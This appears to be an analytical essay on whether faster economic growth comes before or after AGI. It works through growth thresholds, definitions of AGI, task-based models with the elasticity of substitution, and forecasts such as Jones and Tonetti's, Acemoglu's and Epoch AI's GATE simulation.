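# Whether economic growth speeds up before or after the arrival of AGI

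## The two dates and the gap between them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. AI laboratories, survey researchers and forecasting sites publish estimates of when it will arrive. Economists ask whether, and when, AI will make the economy grow faster than it does now. World output has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, as Davidson (2021) notes in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. AGI and a jump in that growth rate are separate events, though people often talk of them as one, and either could come first. AI that does only part of the cognitive work might raise growth years before AGI exists, or measured growth might barely change for years after AGI arrives.

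The conversion gap is the date on which growth first crosses a stated threshold minus the date of AGI. If AGI arrives in 2036 and growth first passes 10 percent in 2040, the gap is plus four years. If growth passes 10 percent in 2036 and AGI arrives in 2040, it is minus four. A forecaster needs the gap, including its sign, to turn a forecast of one date into a forecast of the other. Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021) collects public estimates of nearly this quantity, with a threshold of 25 percent growth in world GDP. Estimates of the gap mean little until the forecaster has specified the threshold, the definition of AGI and the economy being measured.

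### The growth threshold

An economy growing at a constant annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, so changes in the rate that look small have large effects within a decade.

| Annual growth | Years to double | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 |
| 3% | 23 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 14 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |

Most of the literature uses the bottom row. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, applies the term "explosive growth" to growth of gross world product (GWP, the GDP of the whole world) above 30 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, more exactly require GWP in a year to exceed 130 percent of its highest value in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries from disaster. For example, world output rose by about 6 percent in 2021, about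 double the normal rate, but it had fallen by about 3 percent in 2020, so it ended only about 3 percent above its 2019 level. In *The Great Inflection*, a published debate between the economist Clancy and the AI researcher Besiroglu, Besiroglu uses a looser definition that requires at least ten times the past century's growth rate, sustained for a decade. Clancy starts from 2 percent growth in GDP per head and calculates that ten years at 20 percent would produce about ninety years of progress at the old pace.

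A low growth threshold is easier to cross, but it is hard to tell what crossing it means. The world economy grew around 5 percent a year in the 1960s without AI, so a single year of 5 percent growth would not show that anything new had happened.

The choice of threshold can change the sign of the gap. Suppose that world growth is 3 percent in 2026 and rises by one percentage point every year, and that AGI arrives in 2036. Growth then reaches 5 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2033 and 30 percent in 2053, so the conversion gap is minus eight, minus three or plus seventeen years, depending on the threshold. In other scenarios growth never reaches the threshold, so there is no gap to estimate. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects several published scenarios. In one, by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, full automation takes twenty years and growth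 settles at 18 percent. Growth passes 10 percent in that scenario, but unless it overshoots before settling, it never becomes explosive in Davidson's sense. The paper also includes a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, who expects growth to stay at about 5 percent until AI suddenly kills everyone.

### The meaning of AGI

Definitions of AGI differ in which tasks they include, and the one at the head of this section covers only cognitive work. An AI that met it could write the plans for a house and manage the site, but a person or robot would still have to lay the bricks. Full automation comes later, when machines can do every economically useful task, including physical ones, and in several growth models this is when growth accelerates. A forecaster who combines an AGI date from one source with a growth result from a model of full automation leaves out the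 time it takes to automate the physical tasks.

The wording of a question alone can move the forecast date by decades. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report results from a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median forecast was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for "full automation of labor". Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to deployment, which they think the second question includes. That is doubtful, since the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. Much of the 69-year gap may come from asking about tasks in the first question and whole occupations in the second.

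Definitions also differ over whether the AI must be able to do the work or must actually be doing it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) sets the standard at machines that can do every economically valuable task better than people, and adds that they would automate labour only "if implemented". Cost is one reason a capable AI might not be used. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, imagines a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 for each hour of subjective thought. It would count as AGI on any test of ability, but almost no employer would pay for it. He infers that world growth will speed up some time after the AI capabilities that cause it arrive.

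Under a lenient enough definition, AGI has already arrived. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, two AI researchers who argued in 2023 that it had, and observes that the large economic effects have yet to follow. If they are right, the gap between AGI and faster growth is positive and already about three years long, for any threshold well above present growth. A less arbitrary approach is to treat the arrival of AGI as a period. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes later work in which Davidson estimates the time between AI able to automate 20 percent of human cognitive labour, weighted by its economic value in 2020, and AI able to automate about all of it. Growth could cross a low threshold at any point during that period, or after it.

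### The leading country or the world

According to Davidson, GDP per head in the richest countries has grown at a nearly constant rate for 150 years, while the growth of world output has accelerated greatly over the last ten thousand years. Even a modest acceleration would therefore stand out in the richest countries. Poorer countries lack this steady baseline. Besiroglu points out that China, South Korea and others reached double-digit growth while catching up, by adopting technology that existed elsewhere, so a 10 percent year in such a country is not evidence about AI.

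World growth would also lag behind an acceleration that began in one country. If a country with a quarter of world output, roughly the share of the United States at market exchange rates, grew at 10 percent while everyone else stayed at 3 percent, the world would grow at 4.75 percent. The leading country would have reached the 10 percent threshold before the world reached 5 percent. How long the lag lasted would depend on how fast other countries could get the technology and the machines to run it.

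### Cotra's transformative AI

Ajeya Cotra made the best-known attempt to tie AI to growth by definition. In 2020, as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, she wrote a long draft report forecasting "transformative AI". The term predates her report, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) credits it to Holden Karnofsky, who meant AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The paper contrasts this focus on the scale of change with AGI, which describes how versatile a system is. Kokotajlo quotes Cotra as defining transformative AI as software that causes "a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy", assuming people use it everywhere it would be profitable. In an interview with Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she described this as an economy that doubles every two and a half years instead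 of every twenty-five. Elsewhere she gave a range of 20 to 30 percent growth a year, slightly below the 32 percent that this doubling time requires.

Because of the assumption about use, the definition describes what the software could do, and its effects may never appear in measured GDP. Cotra herself said in Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the developers might seek, for instance, a military advantage instead of selling their systems on the open market, and then the growth might never appear. Kokotajlo describes a cold war in which great powers hoard their best AI research, with the same result.

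Cotra's forecasting method has even less to do with GDP. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that she used the human brain and its evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, and then asked when a project could afford that much. Her median estimate for when training becomes affordable is 2050. The trained model would then have to spread through the economy before statisticians could record a change.

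Later writers have not always kept the condition. Davidson's full report, on Open Philanthropy's website, gives Cotra's meaning as AI that drives GWP to grow at about 20 to 30 percent a year, without mentioning profitable use. The Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes the same forecast as an AGI timeline centred on the 2050s and judges that date no longer plausible. Cotra's date has thus been used as both a growth date and an AGI date, though strictly it is neither. Cotra told Filan that a transformative model need not be "full blown AGI" and could be somewhat less capable than a person overall. Her date does limit how early AI alone could push measured world growth to 20 or 30 percent, since AI with that potential must exist first. Growth of 5 or 10 percent could come earlier.

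### Why the remaining tasks matter

Which date comes first depends largely on how output changes when machines can do some tasks but not others. Economists study this with task-based models, in which output comes from many tasks, each done by people or by machines.

If half of a restaurant's staff are cooks and half are waiters, a machine that cooks any dish instantly and for free lets the owner retrain the cooks as waiters and serve twice as many tables. Faster cooking doesn't help her after that, because waiting tables has become the weak link, the task not yet automated that limits total output.

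The elasticity of substitution between tasks, written σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. In this restaurant it is close to zero, because no quantity of food replaces a waiter. If diners are content to serve themselves from a buffet, plentiful food does make up for scarce service, and σ is higher. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. How much cheap machine work can raise the output of the whole economy depends on σ, and so does section two of the argument, the formula for output under partial automation.

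The Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol, follows from a low σ. Once cooking costs nothing, diners pay almost entirely for service, and the restaurant's productivity can improve only as fast as that of its waiters. Across a whole economy, spending also shifts towards whatever improves slowly, and the sectors that improved fastest have come to count for least in total growth. Besiroglu gives the example of farming, whose share of the economy collapsed after machines took over ploughing and harvesting.

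### Two expectations

Many of those who expect growth to rise early accept all of this but doubt that it will matter soon. Besiroglu argues that "digital workers" are computations on chips, so investors can add more by buying chips, which they can't do with people. Human workers who lose one task move to the tasks that remain, and each newly automated task raises the value of those already automated. He estimates that with 75 percent of tasks automated, a tenfold increase in digital workers would match a doubling of all human inputs, and he expects increases of at least that size. High prices for the remaining tasks would also draw investment towards automating them. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that in GATE, a simulation of AI investment and automation, world growth reaches 12 percent when machines do 40 percent of tasks, even with extra frictions in the model. Growth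 of 10 percent would then come well before full automation and quite possibly before AGI, in which case the gap would be negative at that threshold. In these simulations, explosive growth still doesn't arrive until around full automation.

The opposing view is that growth will stay near its trend until machines can do almost everything. Clancy imagines invention as a long series of essential tasks, each of which needs 1 percent more labour every year because new ideas get harder to find. If machines take over 1 percent of the tasks each year, they free just enough workers to meet this need, and growth holds at 2 percent. He thinks this is roughly what happened in the twentieth century, when machines replaced dockworkers and human calculators while American growth stayed near 2 percent. Recent theory partly supports him. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites work by Charles Jones and Christopher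 Tonetti in which σ below 1 slows growth even when AI can automate both production and research. If this is right, AGI in the cognitive sense could arrive while people still do the physical tasks and growth is close to normal, and the gap would be positive, perhaps by decades.

Clancy and Besiroglu agree more about what would cause explosive growth than about how likely it is. Besiroglu grants that it most likely needs accelerating or complete automation, and Clancy grants that a much faster transfer of tasks to machines would produce it. Yet Besiroglu sees a 65 percent chance of explosive growth once AI automates the vast majority of human tasks, and Clancy sees a 10 to 20 percent chance. Much of the difference comes from how fast they expect automation to proceed. Clancy points out that for over a century people have had strong reasons to automate the remaining tasks, and ever more money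 to spend on it, but growth did not speed up. Besiroglu answers that past machines each took over a small piece of production and forced costly changes around it, whereas one general AI system could take over many tasks at once.

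## Output gains when only some tasks are automated

If AI did every cognitive task at no cost and people kept doing the rest as before, output would jump by a fixed proportion and then return to its old growth rate. The size of the jump depends on σ and on the share of spending that used to go to cognitive tasks. AGI could do all the cognitive tasks, so the jump is a first estimate of how much AGI alone would raise output.

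### The size of the gain

The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, write output Y as a combination of the outputs Y₁, Y₂ and so on of all the tasks in the economy. Without their term for general productivity, which stays constant here, the function is

Y^r = α₁Y₁^r + α₂Y₂^r + …, where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Each α is a weight for how much the task matters. People and machines can fully replace each other within any task, so substitution is difficult only between tasks. When σ is below 1, r is negative. A very large number raised to a negative power is close to zero, so a task whose output becomes infinite drops out of the sum, and the remaining terms keep Y finite.

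To find the gain, divide the tasks into those that AI makes infinitely productive and those that it leaves alone. Under competition, a group's share of total spending equals its part of the sum divided by Y^r. If the first group had a share s, the terms of the second group add up to (1 − s)Y^r. Once the first group has dropped out, the new output Y′ satisfies

Y′^r = (1 − s)Y^r

and solving for the ratio gives

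Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the gain is about s when s is small. Software accounts for around 2 percent of American GDP, so free and infinitely good software would raise GDP by about 2 percent. The gain would be 0.9 percent with σ at 0.3, and about 6 percent with σ at 0.75.

Cognitive work accounts for a much larger share of GDP. Workers receive about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for tasks that a remote worker could do at a computer, so s is one third. The formula then gives a gain of 19 percent for σ = 0.3 (they report 18), 50 percent for σ = 0.5 and 238 percent for σ = 0.75. As σ approaches 1, the gain grows without limit.

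When σ is low, unlimited productivity in cognitive tasks raises GDP only a little more than a modest improvement does. Doubling the output of cognitive tasks raises GDP by 14 percent when σ is 0.3, which is three quarters of the gain from unlimited cognitive output. When σ is 0.75, doubling raises GDP by 24 percent, while unlimited output raises it by 238 percent. If σ is low, GDP gains therefore depend much more on how many tasks AI takes over than on how far it surpasses people at them.

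### From a level to a growth rate

How much a 19 percent output gain raises annual growth depends on how many years the gain takes to arrive. Over ten years it adds 1.75 percentage points a year, and over three years just under 6. After that the extra growth stops, but the economy stays 19 percent larger than it would have been.

Suppose the economy would have grown at 2 percent anyway. If the entire gain from free cognitive work came in a single year, growth that year would be about 21 percent, still short of the 30 percent that defines explosive growth. For growth to average even 10 percent, firms would have to automate all cognitive tasks in a little over two years. Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up and then tails off, so growth could briefly pass 10 percent in the middle of a somewhat longer transition.

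A higher σ changes this a lot. Over ten years, the 50 percent gain adds about 4 percentage points to annual growth, which would raise an economy's growth rate from 2 percent to about 6. The 238 percent gain adds 13 points and keeps growth above 10 percent for the whole decade.

### What the static sum leaves out

In the previous section's restaurant example, the owner retrained her cooks as waiters and served twice as many tables. The formula leaves out this gain because it holds the output of every other task fixed, as if the cooks stopped working when the machine arrived.

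If the displaced workers instead take up the remaining human tasks, the labour on those tasks doubles, because cognitive work and other human work each account for a third of GDP. Existing machines still do the last third of the work. The same production function then gives an output gain of 48 percent at σ = 0.3. Machines are now scarce relative to everything else, so the return on capital is high and investors have a reason to build more. If the capital stock grows in proportion to output, the gain reaches 169 percent.

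| What else adjusts when AI does all cognitive tasks | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Displaced workers move to the remaining human tasks | 48% | 100% | 368% |
| Workers move, and capital grows in step with output | 169% | 300% | 1,500% |

The bottom row comes from an expression Jones and Tonetti use for the effect of concentrating labour on fewer tasks, (1/(1 − f))^(1/(1 − σ)), where f is the fraction of human work that machines take over, here one half.

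A gain of 169 percent spread over ten years adds about 10 points a year to growth. With trend growth of 2 percent, the economy would average more than 10 percent growth a year in any transition shorter than about 13 years, and more than 30 percent in one shorter than about four. A low σ alone therefore does not rule out a burst of fast growth, but it does if workers or capital are slow to move, and both probably are. The result in the bottom row requires former lawyers to wire houses as well as electricians do, and the country's buildings, vehicles and machines to increase 2.7-fold.

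*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, lets both adjustments happen partially. Its model covers the United States up to 2030 and sets σ at 0.5. Displaced cognitive workers have trouble finding jobs in other occupations, and the capital stock rises by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in its rental price. In the most extreme of three scenarios, AI can do half of the work that people did before AI, and firms use it for 60 percent of that half, so it does 30 percent of the total. Where firms use it, it more than doubles productivity.

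By the start of 2030, productivity in this scenario is 13.4 percent higher than on a path without AI, the capital stock is 56 percent higher and GDP is 32 percent higher. Capital initially receives 40 percent of national income, so the extra capital alone would raise output by about 20 percent, more than the productivity gain does. Unemployment of nearly 12 percent offsets some of these gains. GDP grows by 15.4 percent in the final year, though AI does only about half of all cognitive work and could do about 80 percent of it. American growth passes 10 percent before AGI exists, so the conversion gap is negative at that threshold.

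Korinek and colleagues attach no probability to the scenario, and it depends heavily on capital being supplied quickly. They acknowledge that their setting for this is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They argue that the capital in question is mostly computing equipment, which a world market finances and which firms can build in a year or two. That seems right for data centres, but less obviously so for the trucks, tools and buildings that a growing number of manual workers would need. The model doesn't distinguish these from computers.

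The static sum also leaves out faster research. Better machines help people invent still better machines, which can raise the growth rate itself. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, however, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would have been. The effect is small because research gets the same share of GDP as it would without AI, so AI raises the research budget only as much as it raises GDP. New ideas also get harder to find, and their benefits take decades to build up. Because the model assumes that discoveries never enable AI to do more tasks, Korinek and colleagues describe their estimate of the research effect as likely a lower bound.

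### One formula, two forecasts

The best-known forecasts for the next decade use simpler arithmetic. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on Hulten's theorem from growth accounting. Under this theorem, the economy-wide productivity gain from small improvements is the sum over all tasks of each task's cost saving multiplied by its share of spending. σ does not appear because, when savings are small, the resulting shifts in spending between tasks barely affect the total.

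In a 2024 paper, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use the same formula and get a result ten times larger. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the inputs to both calculations.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of exposed tasks that firms can profitably automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
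| Average cost saving on those tasks | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of value added, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Gain in total factor productivity over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |

The difference comes from several inputs. If Acemoglu adopted Aghion and Bunel's figure for exposed tasks and kept his other numbers, his estimate would triple to 2.0 percent. Also using their profitability figure would raise it to 4.3 percent, adding their cost saving would bring it to 6.4 percent, and adding their labour share would bring it to 6.8 percent. In proportional terms, nearly half of the gap comes from how much work AI can help with, and another third from how much of that work firms will find worth automating. Economists choose values for these two inputs by judging AI systems and their users, so disagreements about them are mostly about AI rather than economics.

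Neither forecast comes near a growth threshold. Acemoglu's inputs imply that firms profitably automate 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks within ten years. MIT Sloan gives his GDP estimate as closer to 1 percent, since extra capital adds to the productivity gain. Aghion and Bunel estimate a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, which would raise growth from 2 percent to a little under 3 percent.

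Neither forecast assumes AGI. An economist who expected AGI within the decade could raise the exposed share to cover all cognitive work and raise the cost saving too, but the formula becomes unreliable as the savings grow. It keeps each task's share of spending fixed, as would happen if σ were exactly 1. When σ is lower, the share of spending on a task falls as the task gets cheaper, so further improvements in it add less to output. The error is small in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, where the formula gives 14.4 percent and their exact solution gives 13.4 percent. It is much larger for AGI. If the output of all cognitive tasks rose tenfold, fixed shares would imply a 115 percent rise in GDP, while the exact formula with σ = 0.3 gives 19 percent.

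### Estimates of σ

Economists mostly estimate the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how much firms change their mix of machines and workers when wages change relative to the cost of machines. Jones and Tonetti explain why this elasticity, though related to σ, should be higher. When wages rise, buyers shift a little towards the things that machines already make, and firms also hand some tasks from workers to machines. Only the first response reflects σ, but the data usually contain both, so the estimates are upper bounds on σ.

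Jones and Tonetti cite three sources for σ, the elasticity of substitution. A meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues (2022) has a mean estimate of 0.3, Oberfield and Raval (2021) find 0.5 to 0.7, and Young (2025) finds 0.4 to 0.5. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. With Young's estimates, the static gain from automating cognitive work would be between 31 and 50 percent. With 0.7, the top of Oberfield and Raval's range, it would be 158 percent.

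Other modellers choose higher values. Korinek and colleagues' 0.5 goes back to a study of three broad groups of occupations, and they note that published estimates run from below 1 to above it. When σ is above 1, no task is essential and weak links disappear. Jones co-authored both the paper that sets σ at 0.3 and the one that sets it at 0.5. Epoch AI's GATE simulation uses a substitution parameter of about −0.65, which corresponds to r in the production function above. Since σ = 1/(1 − r), σ is about 0.6 and the static gain is 87 percent. Epoch AI warns in its documentation that the model's numerical predictions are much less reliable than its qualitative ones.

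Computers provide a more direct test. A computer chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, and computing has become correspondingly cheaper. If σ were above 1, businesses would have bought so much more computing that the share of income going to computers rose. According to Jones and Tonetti, this share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Firms also moved many new tasks onto computers, which should have pushed the share up, so the fall is even stronger evidence that σ is not above 1.

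Jones and Tonetti's accounts of American growth since 1950 provide another check on σ. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the tasks of American business and estimate how automated each one was in each decade. By its estimates, the share of tasks that were automated rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. In their model, the higher σ is, the more growth this automation should have produced. All other sources of growth, including people getting better at their tasks, must account for the difference between that predicted growth and actual growth. Those sources contributed at most −0.1 percent a year if σ is 0.3, and at most −0.9 percent a year if σ is 0.5. The second figure would mean that for seventy years people were getting worse at their work or the economy was becoming less efficient.

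This favours a low σ, but the result depends on the accuracy of ChatGPT's estimates. When Jones and Tonetti halve the speed of automation, the limit on other sources rises to +1.1 percent a year at σ = 0.3, which easily allows a higher σ. They plan to repeat the measurement many times to check its consistency.

These estimates may not hold for a change as large as AGI. Most of them come from modest changes in wages and prices, and the production function assumes that σ stays the same however far prices move. Computing is the best evidence that σ can stay low when a price falls enormously. But if cognitive work became nearly free, firms would have strong reasons to redesign what they do around it, much as a restaurant might switch to a buffet if food were free. The long-run σ could then be higher than the estimates. Jones and Tonetti treat a new method as a better way of doing an old task,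 and they hold the list of tasks fixed. They report that letting inventors create new goods that need new tasks made the model much more complicated and changed many of its predictions only a little.

People who expect faster growth often dispute σ when they actually disagree about how many tasks will be left over. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, disputes how much weak links will limit growth and forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Its main reason is that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. That is a claim about f, the fraction of human work that machines take over, and how fast it rises. An AI general enough to move on to the next weak link would raise f and could leave σ unchanged.

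### A temporary burst of growth

*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth*, an essay based on an academic paper, argues that automation can cause double-digit growth for years even if f stays well below 100 percent. It first gives reasons why humans may keep doing some tasks. The law protects certain jobs. For example, several state bar associations threatened the start-up DoNotPay with criminal charges when it planned to have an AI give a lawyer instructions during a court case. Customers also sometimes want a person, which is why expensive buildings still employ doormen although automatic doors are common.

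The essay then modifies a 2023 model by Davidson in which the share of tasks that AI can do rises with the computing power used in the largest training run. In the original, a large enough run automates every task. The essay sets a ceiling on the share, and automation stops for good once the share reaches it. The last column below, which is not from the essay, gives the largest rise in output that automation up to each ceiling could cause if σ were 0.3. It uses the expression from the bottom row of the earlier table.

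| Ceiling on automated tasks | Peak growth of GWP | Years of double-digit growth | Largest rise in output at σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | 2037 onwards | no limit |
| 95% | 71% | 2037–2084 | 72-fold |
| 90% | 60% | 2038–2072 | 27-fold |
| 80% | 44% | 2038–2052 | 10-fold |
| 60% | 23% | 2038–2048 | 3.7-fold |
| 40% | 12% | 2044–2049 | 2.1-fold |
| 20% | 6% | none | 1.4-fold |

Growth eventually falls back to the rate at which the slowest task improves, as Jones and Tonetti would also expect. The burst is a rapid gain in the level of output. It still counts if the conversion gap is defined as the first crossing of a threshold. With a ceiling of 60 percent, it would meet a threshold of 10 or 20 percent growth but not 30, and it would fail Besiroglu's looser test of tenfold faster growth for a decade.

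The lower rows fit even a σ of 0.3. Ten years of growth at 10 percent multiply output by 2.6, and a 60 percent ceiling on automation allows 3.7. The higher rows are harder to reconcile with a σ that low. Growth of 10 percent for the 34 years from 2038 to 2072 would raise output at least 25-fold, nearly reaching the 27-fold limit even before allowing for peak growth of 60 percent. That row would require a higher σ, or people would have to get much better at the tasks they keep.

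Speed is a bigger difficulty. To take over 60 percent of human tasks in ten years, machines would have to take over about 9 percent of the remaining ones every year. Jones and Tonetti's estimate for American business since 1950 is 1.7 percent a year, and even in computer manufacturing, the fastest of the industries they studied, it was 4.2 percent between 1987 and 2017. In their model, if machines improve fast enough to hold capital's share of income steady, output per worker grows at about 1.4 times the rate at which machines take over the remaining tasks when σ is 0.3. Growth of 10 percent a year would need machines to take over nearly 7 percent of the remaining tasks annually, four times the historical pace. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) argues that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. The essay and Jones agree that the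 remaining tasks hold output back, but differ on whether AI will take over the other tasks in about a decade or in several.

The essay's model predicts fast growth partly because it assumes that firms use AI as soon as a training run makes it capable. The essay says that growth depends on deployment rather than capability, and suggests that the original model should include a general delay between them. The burst of growth would be just as fast if the delay only moved every date later, but slower if it stretched out the transition. A 3.7-fold rise spread over thirty years instead of ten adds about 4.5 percentage points to annual growth, which would stay well below 10 percent unless adoption were concentrated in the middle of that period.

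The results also depend on details of the set-up that have little to do with economics. With full automation allowed, peak growth is 85 percent in the exercise with ceilings and 109 percent in a second exercise, where double-digit growth also starts two years earlier. I would not rely on the exact dates or peaks, but the pattern across the rows is more trustworthy because it follows from the size of the level gain.

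In the second exercise every task can eventually be automated, but some need far more computing power than others, as robotics might. Without such tasks, double-digit growth begins five years before full automation. It begins six years before if 10 percent of tasks need a thousand times more computing power, and 41 years before if half of all tasks need a billion times more. AGI in the cognitive sense would presumably arrive between the start of double-digit growth and full automation, since the tasks that need the most computing power are largely physical. Double-digit growth would then come before AGI if cognitive automation alone were enough to produce it. That seems possible given the 60 percent row, since the cognitive occupations in Korinek and colleagues' model employ 62 percent of American workers.

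## Models in which growth rises before full automation

The arithmetic so far took the pace of automation as given, but in a real economy that pace depends on how much people invest in AI, which depends in turn on what AI already earns. Epoch AI built this loop into a model of the world economy, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), released in March 2025. In GATE, world growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI can do less than a third of all tasks.

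*GATE* (2025) presents an integrated assessment model, also called GATE, of the type that climate economists use to connect emissions, warming and output. In the model, a single planner makes every investment decision, aiming to maximize the value of households' consumption over time.

### From investment to automated tasks

The planner starts by buying chips. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when GATE came out, cost about $30,000 and could do about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, so a dollar bought roughly 10¹⁸ operations a year. Rapid expansion costs more, because a chip factory takes around two years to build and the rest of the supply chain also grows slowly. About 30 percent of chips break or become obsolete each year, so the planner has to keep buying to maintain the stock.

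The planner can fund research into better hardware, which helps only new purchases, or better software, which helps every chip already in use. *GATE* cites estimates that the computation needed to train an AI to a given standard halves every 9 to 16 months. Effective compute is the number of operations adjusted for these software gains. Both kinds of progress slow down as they approach physical limits, and the amount of heat the Earth can shed caps the total stock of usable computing.

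Without this research, full automation would be unaffordable. The model's default setting requires 10³⁶ operations to train an AI that can do every task, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin report in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode on the model. At the H100's price, that much computation would cost about 10¹⁸ dollars, nearly ten thousand times annual world output.

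Effective compute then determines the share of tasks that AI can do. The planner splits its compute between training larger models and running existing ones. If C is the effective compute in the largest training run, the share of tasks that AI can do is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀)

Here f₀ is the share of tasks automated at the start, C₀ is the level of compute at which AI begins to take over further tasks, and T is the training compute needed for full automation. If f₀ is 10 percent, C₀ is 10³¹ and T is 10³⁶, every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 18 percentage points to the share, until AI can do all tasks at 10³⁶. The planner can also get somewhat more out of a model by letting it work longer on each problem. In one of the paper's examples, using a hundred times more compute when running the model has the same effect as a training run ten times larger.

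Copies of the model run as digital workers on the compute left over from training. The number of digital workers on a task is the compute assigned to that task divided by the compute one worker needs. People and digital workers are interchangeable within a task, but different tasks are poor substitutes for each other. Human and digital labour combine with buildings, ordinary machines and a fixed factor such as land to produce output. Some of the extra output goes back into chips and research, which raises effective compute again.

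### Why AI labour speeds growth

Growth rises early in GATE for the reason Besiroglu gave, that savings can buy more digital workers but not more people. If the number of people stays the same, each additional ordinary machine adds less to output than the last, but a company can train an AI model once and then run as many copies as its chips allow. Andrei Potlogea and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who reported GATE's results in June 2025, identify this ability to add digital workers as the main cause of explosive growth in a range of standard growth models.

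Weak links still limit output. With GATE's σ of about 0.6, the previous section's expression for concentrating labour on fewer tasks gives the most by which automation could multiply output if digital workers were unlimited and other capital kept pace. This limit is 2.5 times the starting level when f is 30 percent and 3.7 times when f is 40 percent. Raising f from 30 to 40 percent therefore raises the limit by 48 percent. An economy that made this change in one year could grow by 48 percent that year. If the change took four years, growth would average 10 percent a year, and if it took ten, only 4 percent.

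Growth therefore depends mostly on how fast the share of automation is rising, so a given share doesn't correspond to any particular growth rate. In GATE the share rises very fast, because the planner foresees the value of full automation and spends enormous sums to reach it.

With GATE's default settings, Potlogea and Ho find that growth may exceed 20 percent when AI can do 30 percent of economically useful tasks. Explosive growth, above 30 percent, requires a share of 50 to 70 percent. Both shares count tasks that AI is able to do, so people may still be doing some of them. GATE puts cognitive and physical tasks on a single scale of difficulty and has no separate date for AGI, so a forecaster has to supply one.

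### Three frictions

Potlogea and Ho thought these results were too aggressive to be plausible, so they tried to slow the model down with three optional changes.

Potlogea and Ho first made the planner undervalue research. When a laboratory finds a better training method, its competitors often learn it too, so the laboratory earns only part of what the discovery is worth. The planner in this version doesn't fully count the wider benefits and therefore spends too little on research. With the undervaluation set at 10, investment in the first year barely changed.

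Uncertainty about how many tasks AI can eventually do had a larger effect. Investors in this version see a 50 percent chance that AI will never do more than 30 percent of tasks and a 50 percent chance that it can eventually do all of them. Chips would earn much less in the first case, so investors buy fewer. This uncertainty and the undervaluation of research together lowered first-year investment from 24 percent of world output to around 15 percent. Investors update their beliefs as AI advances, so once it passes 30 percent of tasks they should know that the 30 percent limit was wrong. By 40 percent, the remaining effect therefore comes from chips and research that they failed to buy earlier.

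The third change assumes that displaced workers cannot move to other tasks. A bookkeeper who loses her work to AI never becomes a nurse, for example, so the remaining human tasks gain no workers. With σ at 0.6, raising automation from 30 to 40 percent then raises the limit on output by 27 percent instead of 48. This is a harsh assumption, since some people would find other work.

Together, the three changes produce the 12 percent growth at 40 percent automation mentioned earlier, about the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the twentieth century, and delay explosive growth until around full automation. They weaken the result that growth rises early but do not reverse it, and they keep the assumption that investment responds on an enormous scale.

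### Whether to believe GATE

In the default simulation, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. They also report that the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. The planner would invest that much because the world pays its workers about $50 trillion a year. If AI could eventually do most of that work, reaching full automation a few years sooner would be worth tens of trillions of dollars.

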